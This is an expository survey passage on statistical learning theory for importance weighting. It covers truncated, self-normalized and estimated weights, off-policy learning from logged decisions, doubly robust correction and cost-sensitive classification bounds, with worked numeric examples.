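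When the weights are unbounded, the inequality above gives nothing. For this case Ma and colleagues analyse a weighted version of kernel ridge regression that replaces every weight above √(n d_2) with that ceiling. With d_2 = 5 and 10,000 examples, the ceiling is 224. Assuming that the kernel's basis functions are bounded, they prove an error of the order of

d_2 k / n

for rank k, up to logarithms. This too is minimax-optimal up to logarithms, because the problems with weights of at most B = d_2 are among those it covers.

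They contrast this with the rate √(d_2 k/n) that follows from the 2010 bounds of Cortes and colleagues. With d_2 = 5, k = 10 and n = 10,000, the new rate is 0.005 and the older one is 0.07. But the new bound also contains a factor of log³ n, which is 781 at this sample size and raises 0.005 to 3.9. Ignoring constants in both bounds and the logarithm in the older one, the new bound becomes smaller only at around 7 billion examples.

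The two rates also bound different quantities. The 2010 bounds limit the gap between risk and weighted empirical risk for every hypothesis in the class, whatever the true function is. Even for a single hypothesis, random noise keeps this gap at order 1/√n. The newer result bounds the squared distance from the estimate to the true function, which is about 1/n when the estimate's coefficients are off by about 1/√n. Ma and colleagues call the older rate suboptimal, which is right for their regression problem, but their faster rate assumes that the true function is in the class.

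### When the class misses the true function

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, drop this assumption for kernel ridge regression. They show that the fitted function converges to the class's best approximation for the source without weights, and to its best approximation for the target with importance weights. If the true function is in the class, the two coincide, which recovers the result of Ma and colleagues. Otherwise they can differ, as in the example of the line and the parabola, even when the class is much richer. For instance, a class of smooth functions may not contain a true function with a jump.

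A rich class may still come close to the true function everywhere, and Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are approximately well specified for this reason. But *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that unweighted learning can multiply even a small misspecification error by the largest weight. Suppose that one function in the class is within 0.01 of the truth at every input, so its mean squared error is at most 0.0001 on both the source and the target. Another function is exactly right except on the group that makes up 0.04% of the source and 4% of the target, where it is off by 0.5. Its mean squared error on the source is also 0.0001, so unweighted learning may not favor the first function, however large the sample. On the target, the second function's error is 0.01, which is 100 times the first function's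 maximum.

How much weighting worsens the bound in such cases depends on how badly the class is misspecified. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, study weighted kernel methods when the true function is too rough to belong to the class but functions in the class can still approximate it. They obtain fast rates for bounded weights, and for unbounded weights under further conditions. Their result without truncation requires the moments of the weights to grow no faster than factorials. Even two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by μ violate this, since E_Q[w^m] = exp(m(m−1)μ²/2).

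Whether to weight therefore depends on whether the class contains the true function, and on what the learner needs to guarantee if it does not. Whether the class contains the true function is hardest to check from source data where it matters most, because regions with large weights have few source examples. A lender with ten high-risk customers among its 100 accepted customers can hardly test whether its model of default holds for high-risk applicants. If the lender trusts the model, it can train without weights and avoid the penalty for a large d_2. If it wants the best rule in its class for all applicants even when the model is wrong, it has to weight the data or collect repayment records from applicants it would normally reject.

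The lender can also train without weights and use them only to check the result. If covariate shift holds, the average weighted loss on a separate test set of accepted customers is an unbiased estimate of the fitted model's risk on all applicants, whether or not the model is correct. Maurer's inequality applies because the fitted model is a single hypothesis chosen before the lender sees the test set.

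## Truncated, normalized and estimated weights

A learner may use weights u(x) in place of the exact weights w(x). Capping or smoothing the largest weights makes a weighted average less variable, although the average then estimates something slightly different from the target risk. Often the exact weights are also unknown and the learner has to estimate them, and one decomposition covers both cases.

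### The price of a different weight

Let R̂_u(h) be the average of u(x_i)L_h(x_i) over the sample. Adding and subtracting its expectation gives

R(h) − R̂_u(h) = E_Q[(w − u) L_h] + ( E_Q[u L_h] − R̂_u(h) ).

The first term is a bias, which stays the same however large the sample is. For a loss between 0 and 1, its size is at most E_Q|w − u|. The second term is the sampling error of a loss weighted by u, so the earlier bounds apply to it with E_Q[u²] in place of d_2. Cortes and colleagues prove a version for a whole hypothesis class, with the same power of 3/8 as in their main theorem. For one fixed hypothesis, Maurer's inequality gives a simpler version. With probability at least 1 − δ,

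R(h) ≤ R̂_u(h) + E_Q[(w − u)⁺] + √( 2E_Q[u²] log(1/δ)/n ),

where (w − u)⁺ is w − u if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

Truncation sets u = min(w, θ) for some ceiling θ. In the earlier example, a group makes up 4% of the target and 0.04% of the source, so its members have weight 100 and everyone else has weight 0.96. A ceiling of 10 lowers each member's weight by 90, which introduces a bias of at most 0.0004 × 90 = 0.036 but reduces the second moment from 4.92 to 0.96. The last three columns add the largest possible bias to the sampling term, with δ = 0.05.

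| Ceiling | Largest bias | Second moment | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.92 | 0.172 | 0.054 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 1.92 | 0.127 | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| 25 | 0.030 | 1.17 | 0.114 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.96 | 0.112 | 0.060 | 0.044 |

A ceiling of 10 lowers the error term by about a third with 1,000 examples, makes little difference with 10,000, and makes the guarantee two and a half times worse with 100,000. A sensible ceiling therefore rises with the sample size.

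Truncation helps more in the other direction, where a few examples with large weights can push the estimate too high. For weights with no upper limit, Chebyshev's inequality gave an error term of 1 in this direction at d_2 = 5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001. If the weights are truncated at θ = √(n d_2/log(2/δ)), which is about 81, Bernstein's inequality applies with M = 81 and gives an error term of 0.13. The bias from truncation is at most d_2/(4θ), or 0.015, because w − θ never exceeds w²/(4θ). A similar ceiling, √(n d_2), appeared in the truncated version of kernel ridge regression.

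### Averaging and capping

The decomposition suggests choosing u to minimize the bias plus a multiple of the square root of the second moment. Cortes and colleagues tried this in 2010 with a simple family of weights. They sorted the examples by weight, divided them into quantiles (groups of equal size) and gave each example the average weight of its quantile. Using a single quantile is equivalent to not weighting, and using one quantile per example keeps the exact weights. They chose the number of quantiles by cross-validation.

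They tested this on their two-dimensional task with σ_Q = 0.75σ_P, where exact weights already work. The averaged weights converged faster than the exact ones. Capping the weights changed nothing until the cap reached the largest 1% of them, and then it made the results worse.

Averaging keeps the total weight the same, so it causes a bias only where weight and loss vary together within a quantile, whereas capping removes weight from a whole region. In this task, half of the target surrounds the point (0, 2), where the source has no centre. The few source points in that direction have some of the largest weights and provide most of the learner's information about that half of the target.

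The rare group shows how capping can mislead a learner even with unlimited data. Suppose one hypothesis is wrong on the entire group and right elsewhere, so its risk is 0.04. Another is right on the group and wrong on 1% of everyone else, so its risk is 0.0096. With a ceiling of 10, the first hypothesis has an expected weighted loss of 0.0004 × 10 = 0.004, so the learner picks it. The same happens with any ceiling below 24.

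Cortes and colleagues expect capping large weights to help less when the weights are truly large than when estimation errors inflate them. Their evidence comes from one synthetic task, but their argument is general.

### Dividing the weights by their sum

Self-normalized weights are w(x_i)/W, where W is the sum of the weights in the sample. No weight can exceed 1, and a learner needs to know w only up to a constant factor. But the loss estimate is no longer unbiased. With a single example, the weight is always 1, so the estimate is the unweighted loss on a source example.

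The normalized and the ordinary weighted risk differ by the normalized risk times (1 − W/n), which is at most |1 − W/n|. Since W/n has mean 1 and variance (d_2 − 1)/n, the difference goes to zero as n grows whenever d_2 is finite. With d_2 = 5 and n = 10,000, the typical difference is at most 0.02. Cortes and colleagues use the same quantity to bound the change in each weight. Their bound is uninformative here, because even a weight of 100 is only 0.01 after division by n, but the bound on the difference in total risk is useful.

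For large n, the variance of the normalized estimate is about E_Q[w²(L_h − R)²]/n. Subtracting R removes the error caused by random variation in the total weight. In the lending example, when the hypothesis is wrong on exactly the high-risk half of applicants, the variance of its estimated risk is 2.25/n with ordinary weights, 1.25/n with rejection sampling and 0.69/n with normalized weights. With 100 customers, the normalized estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.083 and a bias of only about −0.011. The gain is small when all the errors fall on a rare group. For the hypothesis that is wrong on the whole 4% group, normalizing lowers the variance only from 4.0/n to 3.7/n.

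### Learning from logged decisions

Altered weights are most common in learning from logged decisions. If a company took action a in context x (such as what it knew about the user), the weight is π(a|x)/π_0(a|x), where π is the new policy and π_0 is the old one. The company knows this weight exactly if it recorded π_0.

A learner that simply maximizes the weighted reward tends to pick a policy whose estimated reward is high because of one lucky log entry with a huge weight.

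*Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of limiting how large these weights get. The table shows their effect on the weight of an action that has probability 0.8 under the new policy and either 0.001 or 0.5 under the old one.

| Method | Formula, with one choice of constant | Old probability 0.001 | Old probability 0.5 |
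|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | π/π_0 | 800 | 1.6 |
| Clipping | π/max(π_0, 0.1) | 8 | 1.6 |
| Implicit exploration | π/(π_0 + 0.1) | 7.9 | 1.33 |
| Exponential smoothing | π/π_0^0.5 | 25.3 | 1.13 |
| Harmonic | w/(0.1w + 0.9) | 9.9 | 1.51 |

Methods that alter the weights usually also use pessimism. The learner computes an error term f(π) for each policy and chooses the policy with the highest lower bound, V̂(π) − f(π), where V̂ is the estimated reward. For a loss, it adds f(π) to the estimated loss and minimizes the sum. For example, the learner prefers a policy with an estimated reward of 0.30 and an error term of 0.02 to one with 0.40 and 0.15, because the lower bounds are 0.28 and 0.25.

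If the error terms hold in both directions for every policy, the chosen policy π̂ and the best policy π* satisfy

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − f(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − f(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2f(π*).

The loss from choosing π̂ is therefore at most 2f(π*). For this bound to be small, the logs must cover the best policy's actions well, but they can cover other actions poorly. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) calls this property single-policy concentrability and traces the pessimism principle to a 2015 paper by Swaminathan and Joachims.

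A lower bound on the reward is useful for learning only if there is also a limit on how far it can fall below the true value. As Aouali and colleagues point out, zero is a valid lower bound on any reward between 0 and 1, but the learner would gain no information by maximizing it.

### A smoothed weight and its one-sided guarantee

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, looked for the weight that gives the tightest bound within a broad class. Their estimate replaces the weighted reward wr with

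log(1 + λwr)/λ

for a small positive λ. With λ = 0.01 and a reward of 1, a weight of 1.6 counts as 1.59 and a weight of 800 as 220.

The logarithm suits the standard proof, which bounds the expected value of an exponential. The exponential of the sum of log(1 + λw_i r_i) is the product of the factors 1 + λw_i r_i. These are independent, and each has expectation 1 + λV(π), so the product has expectation (1 + λV(π))^n, which is at most exp(nλV(π)). By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

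smoothed estimate ≤ V(π) + log(1/δ)/(λn).

This bound contains neither M nor d_2. For a finite class, the union bound adds the logarithm of the number of policies, but the error term is still the same for every policy. Subtracting it doesn't change the ranking, so a pessimistic learner picks the policy with the highest smoothed estimate.

The second moment matters only for the best policy, whose estimate must not be too low. Smoothing lowers that policy's expected estimate by at most λd_2/2, because log(1 + y) ≥ y − y²/2, and Maurer's inequality limits the remaining shortfall. With a million policies, 10,000 logged decisions, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and d_2 = 5 for the best policy, the chosen policy's expected reward is within 0.26 of the best, even if other policies have weights of 10^100.

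Implicit exploration, which Gabbianelli and colleagues analyse, has the same advantage. For a deterministic policy, the implicit-exploration estimate never exceeds the smoothed estimate with λ equal to twice the added constant, because y/(1 + y/2) ≤ log(1 + y). Both methods exploit the fact that only overestimates of a reward have a heavy tail. Clipping is older and more common, but Gabbianelli and colleagues knew of no earlier work that bounded how far a policy learned with clipped weights falls short of the best one.

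*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) points out that the term standing in for the variance does not vanish even when the old policy was already the best one. In the calculation above, all the weights are then 1, so d_2 is 1 rather than 0. The paper changes the objective and its estimate so that the learner can retrain as new batches of decisions arrive, and obtains faster convergence.

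### Comparing the altered weights

Studies of altered weights had usually introduced a new weight together with a new penalty, so it was unclear which of the two improved the results. Aouali and colleagues separate them with one PAC-Bayes bound that covers many kinds of weight. The bound adds up three things: a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the learner's distribution over policies moves away from one fixed in advance, the second moment of the altered weights, and their bias. For a context x, the bias term is

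Σ_a |π(a|x) − π_0(a|x) · u(x, a)|,

averaged over the contexts in the log. The learner can compute it because it knows both policies.

The experiments turned two image data sets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, into logs. The image is the context, the guessed label is the action, and a correct guess earns a reward. The old policy was trained on 5% of the training images, and its quality was varied. Clipping, implicit exploration and exponential smoothing performed about equally well when the learner minimized the bound, and the harmonic weight did somewhat worse. A simpler penalty, with three constants to tune, gave better results, and exponential smoothing then did slightly better than the others. Every method reached the best performance for at least one setting of its constant.

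An earlier paper by the same group credited exponential smoothing with large improvements, but the new results suggest that the penalty may have been responsible. However, these problems have only ten actions, and the experiments with the full bound tuned one of its constants on the data, which the theorem does not allow. The bound is also two-sided, so it treats the harmless and dangerous tails alike.

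In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) argues that with very many actions, the main difficulty is optimizing the objective, not estimating the reward accurately. On data sets with up to a million actions, objectives that were easier to optimize did consistently better than more sophisticated estimates.

### Weights estimated from data

A lender or a hospital rarely knows the source and target densities, but it can estimate the weights if it has unlabeled inputs from both distributions. Setting u = ŵ in the decomposition shows that using an estimated weight ŵ adds at most E_Q|w − ŵ| to the error.

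Weight estimates are least accurate where the source has few points, which is also where the weights are largest. In a source sample of 10,000, the rare group has about four members. Even if the group is known to make up 4% of the target, its estimated weight is 400 if the sample contains one member, 200 if it contains two and 67 if it contains six.

A common method, least-squares importance fitting, minimizes half the average squared weight over the source sample minus the average weight over the target sample. If a group makes up a fraction q̂ of the source sample and p̂ of the target sample, a weight c for the group contributes c²q̂/2 − cp̂, which is smallest at c = p̂/q̂. If the group appears in the target sample but not in the source sample, raising c lowers the objective without limit. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel,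 2026) describes this failure for a target that puts extra probability on a small cube. The two distributions can be close overall even when the weight inside the cube is very large.

Estimating the weights from the training sample can cancel part of the error. The group has the correct 4% share of the total weight whether the sample contains one member with a weight of 400 or two with a weight of 200 each. The training loss on the group then depends on the losses of those one or two people, but not on how many members the sample contains.

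Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, bound the effect of estimated weights on what a learner produces. The labeled data are a biased part of a larger unlabeled sample from the target, like accepted customers among all applicants. Each group's weight is proportional to 1/p, where p is the fraction of the group that has labels. For kernel methods with a penalty on complex functions, exact and estimated weights lead to hypotheses whose risks differ by at most a constant times

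B² √( log(2m/δ) / n_0 ).

Here B is the largest value of 1/p (true or estimated), m is the number of groups, and n_0 is about the number of unlabeled examples in the rarest group that has any labels. The constant decreases as the penalty increases. B is squared because a small error e in p changes 1/p by about e/p².

The bound is very loose. In the lending example, B is about 10, and the expression falls to 0.1 only when each group has about 4.4 million applicants. In practice, 5,000 high-risk applicants are enough to estimate that group's weight to within about 4%.

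The 2008 paper also tests two weighting methods on nine regression data sets, using biased samples that the experimenters had selected as good candidates for correction. One method, which computes a weight for each cluster of similar examples, had a lower mean error than no weighting on all nine. The other, kernel mean matching, chooses weights so that the average features of the weighted sample match those of the target. It had a lower mean error than no weighting on only five. On two data sets, the cluster weights had a lower mean error than the exact weights, and on one of these the difference was larger than the scatter between runs. Averaging within clusters and the cancellation described above could both explain this.

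### Estimates when the true weights are unbounded

Many methods for estimating weights search only among bounded functions, so they cannot represent an unbounded weight. Liu and colleagues get around this in three steps. They first estimate the relative weight

φ = w/(αw + 1 − α),

which compares the target with a mixture of the two distributions and never exceeds 1/α. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary weight.

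Converting φ to a weight magnifies errors in φ. With α = 1/2, weights of 100 and 200 correspond to φ = 1.980 and φ = 1.990, so an error of 0.01 in φ can double the weight. The cap, which rises slowly with the sample size, limits this effect.

Their error bound depends on how smooth φ is, measured by a number ι of at least 1/2, and on the highest order k for which E_Q[w^k] is finite. With N unlabeled inputs from each distribution, the root-mean-square error of the estimated weights is of the order of

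N^( −(1 − 4/k) · ι/(2ι + 1) ).

The theorem assumes only that k > 2, but the bound shrinks only if k > 4. If all moments are finite, as in the earlier example with target density −log(x), the rate for ι = 1 is close to N^(−1/3). With k = 8, it is N^(−1/6).

Liu and colleagues then use these weights in kernel regression. When all moments are finite, they obtain a nearly optimal rate for n labeled examples if the number of unlabeled inputs is at least n^(1 + 1/(2ι)). For 10,000 labeled examples, this threshold is about a million unlabeled inputs from each distribution at ι = 1 and 100 million at ι = 1/2, ignoring constants. The analysis also assumes that the true function belongs to the class, which is when weighting is least necessary.

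Wang and Goel search only among functions capped at B, so they do not try to recover weights above B. The cap also stabilizes the estimation itself, which capping a finished estimate cannot do. The bias is E_Q[(w − B)⁺], as in the truncation example. At B = 1 it equals the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

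Reducing the mean squared error relative to the capped true weights to ε requires on the order of B⁴ log(1/δ)/ε² source examples, plus a term for the size of the class. This number doesn't depend on higher moments of the true weights, but the B⁴ factor can make it large. With B = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 300 million before constants. Finding the best capped function can also be computationally hard, even for linear classes.

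Their application is conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Capping the weights can make the sets too small, so the method uses a somewhat higher target probability. It estimates the necessary increase using the bias, which is 1 minus the average capped weight. For the rare group with B = 10, the average is 0.964, so the bias is 0.036.

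Another approach is to estimate the weights from fewer features. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) first learns a short summary of the input from the source labels and then estimates weights for the summary. Its bound adds the error of the predictor to the error of the weights. If the predictor and the weights both have smoothness β, the total error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β + d)), where d is the number of features in the summary, not the input. At β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with 5 features and 2^52 times as much with 100. This rate requires bounded weights and a summary that keeps all the information in the input about the label. A summary learned from source labels may miss a feature that matters mainly in the target.

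### Doubly robust correction

Instead of relying on the weights alone, a learner can combine them with a preliminary prediction of the label. Let f_0 be a preliminary model and f the final model. The doubly robust method minimizes

average over the source of ŵ(x) [ (y − f(x))² − (f_0(x) − f(x))² ] + average over the target of (f_0(x) − f(x))².

The last term treats the predictions of f_0 as labels for the unlabeled target inputs. The first term uses the weighted source data to correct the mistakes that this causes. If f* is the true regression function, the expected value of the objective differs from the target risk by

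E_Q[ (ŵ − w)(f* − f_0)(f* + f_0 − 2f) ],

apart from a term that does not depend on f. The difference vanishes if either the weights or the preliminary model is exactly right.

Lee and Ma (2025) turn this into a finite-sample bound in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*. The squared distance between the final model and f*, averaged over the target, is at most four times the product of the two preliminary errors (root-mean-square, under the source), plus sampling terms of order 1/√n for common classes. If both errors are 0.1, the first term is 0.04. If both shrink as n^(−1/4), their product shrinks as n^(−1/2), as fast as the sampling terms, whereas the bound for plugging in estimated weights would shrink only as n^(−1/4).

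The theorem assumes that f* is in the class and that labels, predictions and estimated weights are bounded. The largest estimated weight multiplies the sampling terms. If that weight is 100, with 10,000 examples from each distribution and δ = 0.05, one sampling term alone is about 70, although the squared distance can never exceed 4. Correcting for errors in the weights therefore does not stop large weights from loosening the bound.

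For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, Lee and Ma also give a faster rate of 1/n, which they describe as independent of the accuracy of both preliminary estimates. It cannot hold that generally. Suppose that the source and target are identical, every label is 0, and the model predicts a single constant c. If ŵ is 0.5 everywhere and f_0 is 0.5 everywhere, the objective is

0.5c² + 0.5(0.5 − c)²,

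which is smallest at c = 0.25. The squared error is then 0.0625 at every sample size. A rate of 1/n therefore needs at least one of the two preliminary estimates to improve as the data grow, or their errors to cancel.

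## Losses weighted by the cost of a mistake

Cost weights affect a generalization bound much as importance weights do, but with the advantage that a fixed table of costs always has a largest entry.

### Cost matrices and the decision threshold

The table of costs, or cost matrix, has four entries when there are two classes, positive and negative. Elkan calls a matrix reasonable if, for each true class, the wrong prediction costs more than the right one. If only one class violates this condition, the best policy is to predict the same class for every example.

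Suppose that a case with a given input is positive with probability η. Predicting "positive" has the lower expected cost when

If η is the probability that an example is positive given its input, then predicting positive has an expected cost no higher than predicting negative exactly when (1 − η) · (cost of a false alarm − cost of a correct negative) ≤ η · (cost of a miss − cost of a correct positive).

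Only the ratio of the two differences affects the decision. If C is the second difference divided by the first, the rule is to predict "positive" whenever

η ≥ 1/(1 + C).

When the two kinds of mistake have equal costs, the threshold is the usual one half. With C = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.001, so the best decision is to raise an alarm even when the case is 99.8% likely to be negative.

For the German credit data, where C is 5, the rule is to refuse any applicant whose probability of default is at least 1/6. Elkan objects that the published cost matrix has different entries for refusing good and bad applicants, although a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Suppose one bank refuses one good and one bad applicant and accepts one of each. It gains 1 and loses 5, a net loss of 4. A second bank accepts four applicants who all repay,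 and gains 4. The two results differ by 8, but the published matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. The threshold is still right because the error adds the same amount to both entries for good customers. The error only distorts comparisons between groups with different numbers of good customers.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses $20. Approving a payment of x dollars loses x if it is fraudulent and earns 0.02x if it is not. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 3.8%. The ratio C never exceeds 50 here, but both costs grow with the payment, so the weights in the loss have no upper limit.

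### Costs as a change of distribution

From here on, a miss costs C, a false alarm costs 1 and a correct prediction costs nothing. The cost-weighted risk of a hypothesis is

R_C(h) = C · (missed-positive rate) + (false-alarm rate),

where both rates are fractions of all cases. Let v be C for a positive case and 1 for a negative one, and let p now be the fraction of cases that are positive. The average of v is

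Z = Cp + 1 − p.

Multiplying the probability of every case by v/Z gives a new distribution, tilted towards the positives. Its probabilities sum to 1 because Z is the average of v. The ordinary error rate of h on this tilted distribution is

Σ Q(x, y) · (v(y)/Z) · [h is wrong on (x, y)] = R_C(h)/Z,

where the bracket is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Since Z does not depend on h, the hypothesis with the lowest cost-weighted risk is also the one with the lowest error rate on the tilted distribution.

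The tilted distribution serves as the target P, and v/Z is the importance weight. The earlier bounds therefore apply, with every error term multiplied by Z to convert it back into units of cost. The tilt makes one class more common but leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged, so this is not covariate shift. However, the bounds require only the ratio of the tilted probability to the original probability for each pair of input and label, which is known exactly here.

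Some performance measures set the relative costs of mistakes implicitly. The F1 measure, common where positives are rare, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of positives that the classifier finds). It is a ratio of two averages, so it isn't the expected value of any loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, show that optimizing such a ratio is equivalent to minimizing a cost-weighted risk whose costs depend on the best attainable value of the ratio. If the best attainable F1 is F*, their formula counts a miss as (2 − F*)/F* false alarms, which is 3 when F* is 0.5 and 19 when F* is 0.1. F* isn't known in advance, so the learning algorithm has to search for the right costs.

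### A better bound for a low-risk classifier

The cost-weighted loss on one case is 0, 1 or C. When C is at least 1, the square of each of these values is at most C times the value itself. Taking expectations gives

E[loss²] ≤ C · R_C(h).

A hypothesis with low risk therefore also has low variance. The earlier lemma gives the same inequality for importance weights, with their upper bound M in place of C.

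Take C = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, and a hypothesis with a true risk of 0.1. Hoeffding's one-sided error term is

1,000 · √(3.0/200,000) ≈ 3.9,

which is 39 times the risk. For Bernstein's inequality, the second moment is at most 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The square-root term is then 0.077 and the term with the largest cost is 0.020, for a total of about 0.10. Ignoring the risk would give a much weaker result. If 1% of cases are positive, the average squared weight is about 10,000, and the square-root term alone is 0.77.

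The risk is unknown in practice, but Maurer's inequality with a second moment of C · R_C(h) can be solved for it. Writing a for 2C log(1/δ)/n, which is 0.06 here, and R̂ for the cost-weighted average loss in the sample, the result is

R_C(h) ≤ R̂ + a/2 + √(aR̂ + a²/4).

The upper bound on the true risk is 0.21 when the observed risk is 0.1, and 0.06 when the observed risk is 0. In the second case, the direct argument from the section on bounded weights gives a bound half as large, C log(1/δ)/n = 0.03.

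These figures are for one hypothesis fixed in advance. With a million hypotheses, the square-root term for a risk of 0.1 rises from 0.077 to 0.18.

### One positive in ten thousand

Suppose one case in 10,000 is positive and a miss costs 10,000. Then Z is almost exactly 2, and positives make up half of the tilted distribution. Each positive has an importance weight of 5,000 and each negative a weight of 0.5.

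If s is the share of positives in the tilted distribution, the second moment of the weights is

d_2 = s²/p + (1 − s)²/(1 − p).

Here it is about 2,500, so 100,000 examples have an effective sample size of 40. Other costs give the following values for the same p and n.

| Cost of a miss, C | Share of positives after tilting | d_2 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 100,000 |
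| 100 | 1% | 2.0 | 51,000 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 83 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 2,500 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 9,800 | 10.2 |

The decline in effective sample size levels off as C grows. The share s cannot exceed 1, so d_2 cannot exceed 1/p when positives are the rarer class. The effective sample size therefore never falls below np, the expected number of positives in the sample, which is 10 here.

The same number limits how precisely anyone can measure the misses. Suppose that a classifier misses a fraction m of all cases. The sample estimate of m has a standard deviation of about √(m/n) when m is small. Misses contribute Cm to the risk, and the standard deviation of that contribution is C√(m/n). Dividing one by the other gives a relative error of

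1/√(nm),

and C has cancelled. For a classifier that misses every positive, m equals p and the relative error is 1/√(np), or 32%. Raising C from 10,000 to a million multiplies both the estimated cost and its error by 100. So a larger cost changes which hypothesis the learner prefers, but it adds no information about how often that hypothesis fails, even if C stands for a catastrophe.

The fewer positives a classifier misses, the larger the relative error in its estimated miss rate. A classifier that misses a tenth of the positives makes one such mistake on average in a sample of 100,000 cases. It has a 37% chance of making none, and the relative error of the estimate is 100%. If the sample contains ten positives and the classifier finds them all, it could still miss up to 26% of positives in general, at 95% confidence. With C = 10,000, those misses would add 0.26 to the risk.

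Collecting more data helps only if it brings in more positives. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, argue that earlier theory did not deal adequately with a class whose probability p tends to zero. For that case, they prove a fast-rate bound, which shrinks faster than the usual square-root rate, for a learner that minimizes a class-balanced risk. But if p falls in proportion to 1/n, the expected number of positives stays the same as the sample size n grows.

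### Sampling in proportion to cost

*Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting* (Zadrozny, Langford and Abe, 2003) proposed a method for learners that cannot handle weights. It keeps each example with probability equal to its cost divided by the largest cost, so low-cost examples are discarded more often. This is rejection sampling with the tilted distribution as the target.

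With two costs, the method keeps every positive and one negative in C. The fraction it keeps is the average cost divided by the largest,

Z/C = p + (1 − p)/C.

In the example this is 0.0002, which leaves 20 of the 100,000 cases, about ten from each class. Hoeffding's error term is 0.55 for 20 unweighted examples, after multiplying by Z = 2, and 39 for the full weighted sample. Discarding data improves Hoeffding's guarantee here, as it did for importance weights.

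However, ten negatives are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, so Zadrozny, Langford and Abe draw many samples, train a classifier on each and average the results. Each sample has the same ten positives but different negatives, so the average uses much more of the information about the negatives than a single sample would.

Elkan had already worked out how to rebalance the classes. To move a learner's threshold from t_0 to t, one multiplies the number of negatives by

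(t/(1 − t)) · ((1 − t_0)/t_0).

If a learner's threshold is one half and the target threshold is 1/(1 + C), the factor is 1/C, which is also the fraction of negatives that cost-proportionate sampling keeps.

Probabilities learned from rebalanced data need converting before they can be read as real frequencies. If the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, the conversion multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the class odds in the real population to those in the training data. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of each class may give a case a 90% chance of being positive, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a population with one positive in 10,000, the probability for that case is 0.09%. This is still above the 0.01% threshold for C = 10,000, so raising an alarm is the right decision.

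Elkan advises against rebalancing for standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners. He argues that it is better to train on the data as they are, estimate the probability of each class and then apply the threshold. A Bayesian learner models each class separately, so rebalancing changes only its estimate of how common each class is. For decision trees, Elkan proves that class balance does not affect one standard rule for choosing splits, and he expects it to have only small effects on the others. Class balance matters more for pruning. When one class is rare, pruning can reduce the tree to a single node that always predicts the common class, so he favours little or no pruning.

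Moving the threshold works well if the estimated probabilities are right. Parra and co-authors show that applying the threshold to a maximum-likelihood fit is asymptotically optimal when the model includes the true probabilities. Similarly, Shimodaira showed that a correct model needs no importance weights. Both results assume a correct model. At C = 10,000 the decision depends on whether a probability is above or below 0.0001, and a misspecified model that fits well on average can be wrong by a large factor near that threshold. Weighting makes the model fit the cases that affect the decision more closely, but the fit then relies on the same ten positives.

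### What no learner can avoid

Kamalaruban and Williamson (2018), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification*, ask how much worse than the best possible classifier a learner must sometimes do. They scale the costs to sum to 1, so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The threshold is then c itself, and c = 1/(1 + C). Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The class has VC dimension V of at least 2, and the sample has at least V examples.
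- The best classifier belongs to the class.
- For every input, the probability of a positive differs from c by at least a margin h, which is between 0 and the smaller of c and 1 − c.

For C ≥ 1, every learner then has an expected excess risk, on some distribution that meets these conditions, of at least a constant times

c · min( √(cV/n), cV/(nh) ).

With no margin, the bound shrinks as 1/√n. With the largest possible margin, h = c, it shrinks as 1/n.

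The formula gives a weak bound when C is large. Multiplying by 1 + C restores the original units, in which a false alarm costs 1, and the bound without a margin becomes √(V/((1 + C)n)). This falls as C rises, as if larger costs made learning easier. For example, suppose that all inputs look alike, C is 1,000 and n is 100,000. The learner has to decide whether the rate of positives is above or below about 0.001. If the true rate is 0.0009 or 0.0011, random variation in the number of positives leads it to the wrong decision about one time in six, which costs an extra 0.1 per case. With V set to 1, the bound is only 0.0001.

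The theorem is correct but loose, and the extra factor c comes from one step in the proof. Kamalaruban and Williamson bound the difficulty of telling two distributions apart with an inequality that holds for any value of a parameter between 0 and 1. They set this parameter to c. Setting it to one half removes the leading factor c from the result, at least once n exceeds about V(1 + C). In the original units the lower bound is then of the order of

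min( √((1 + C)V/n), V/(nh) ).

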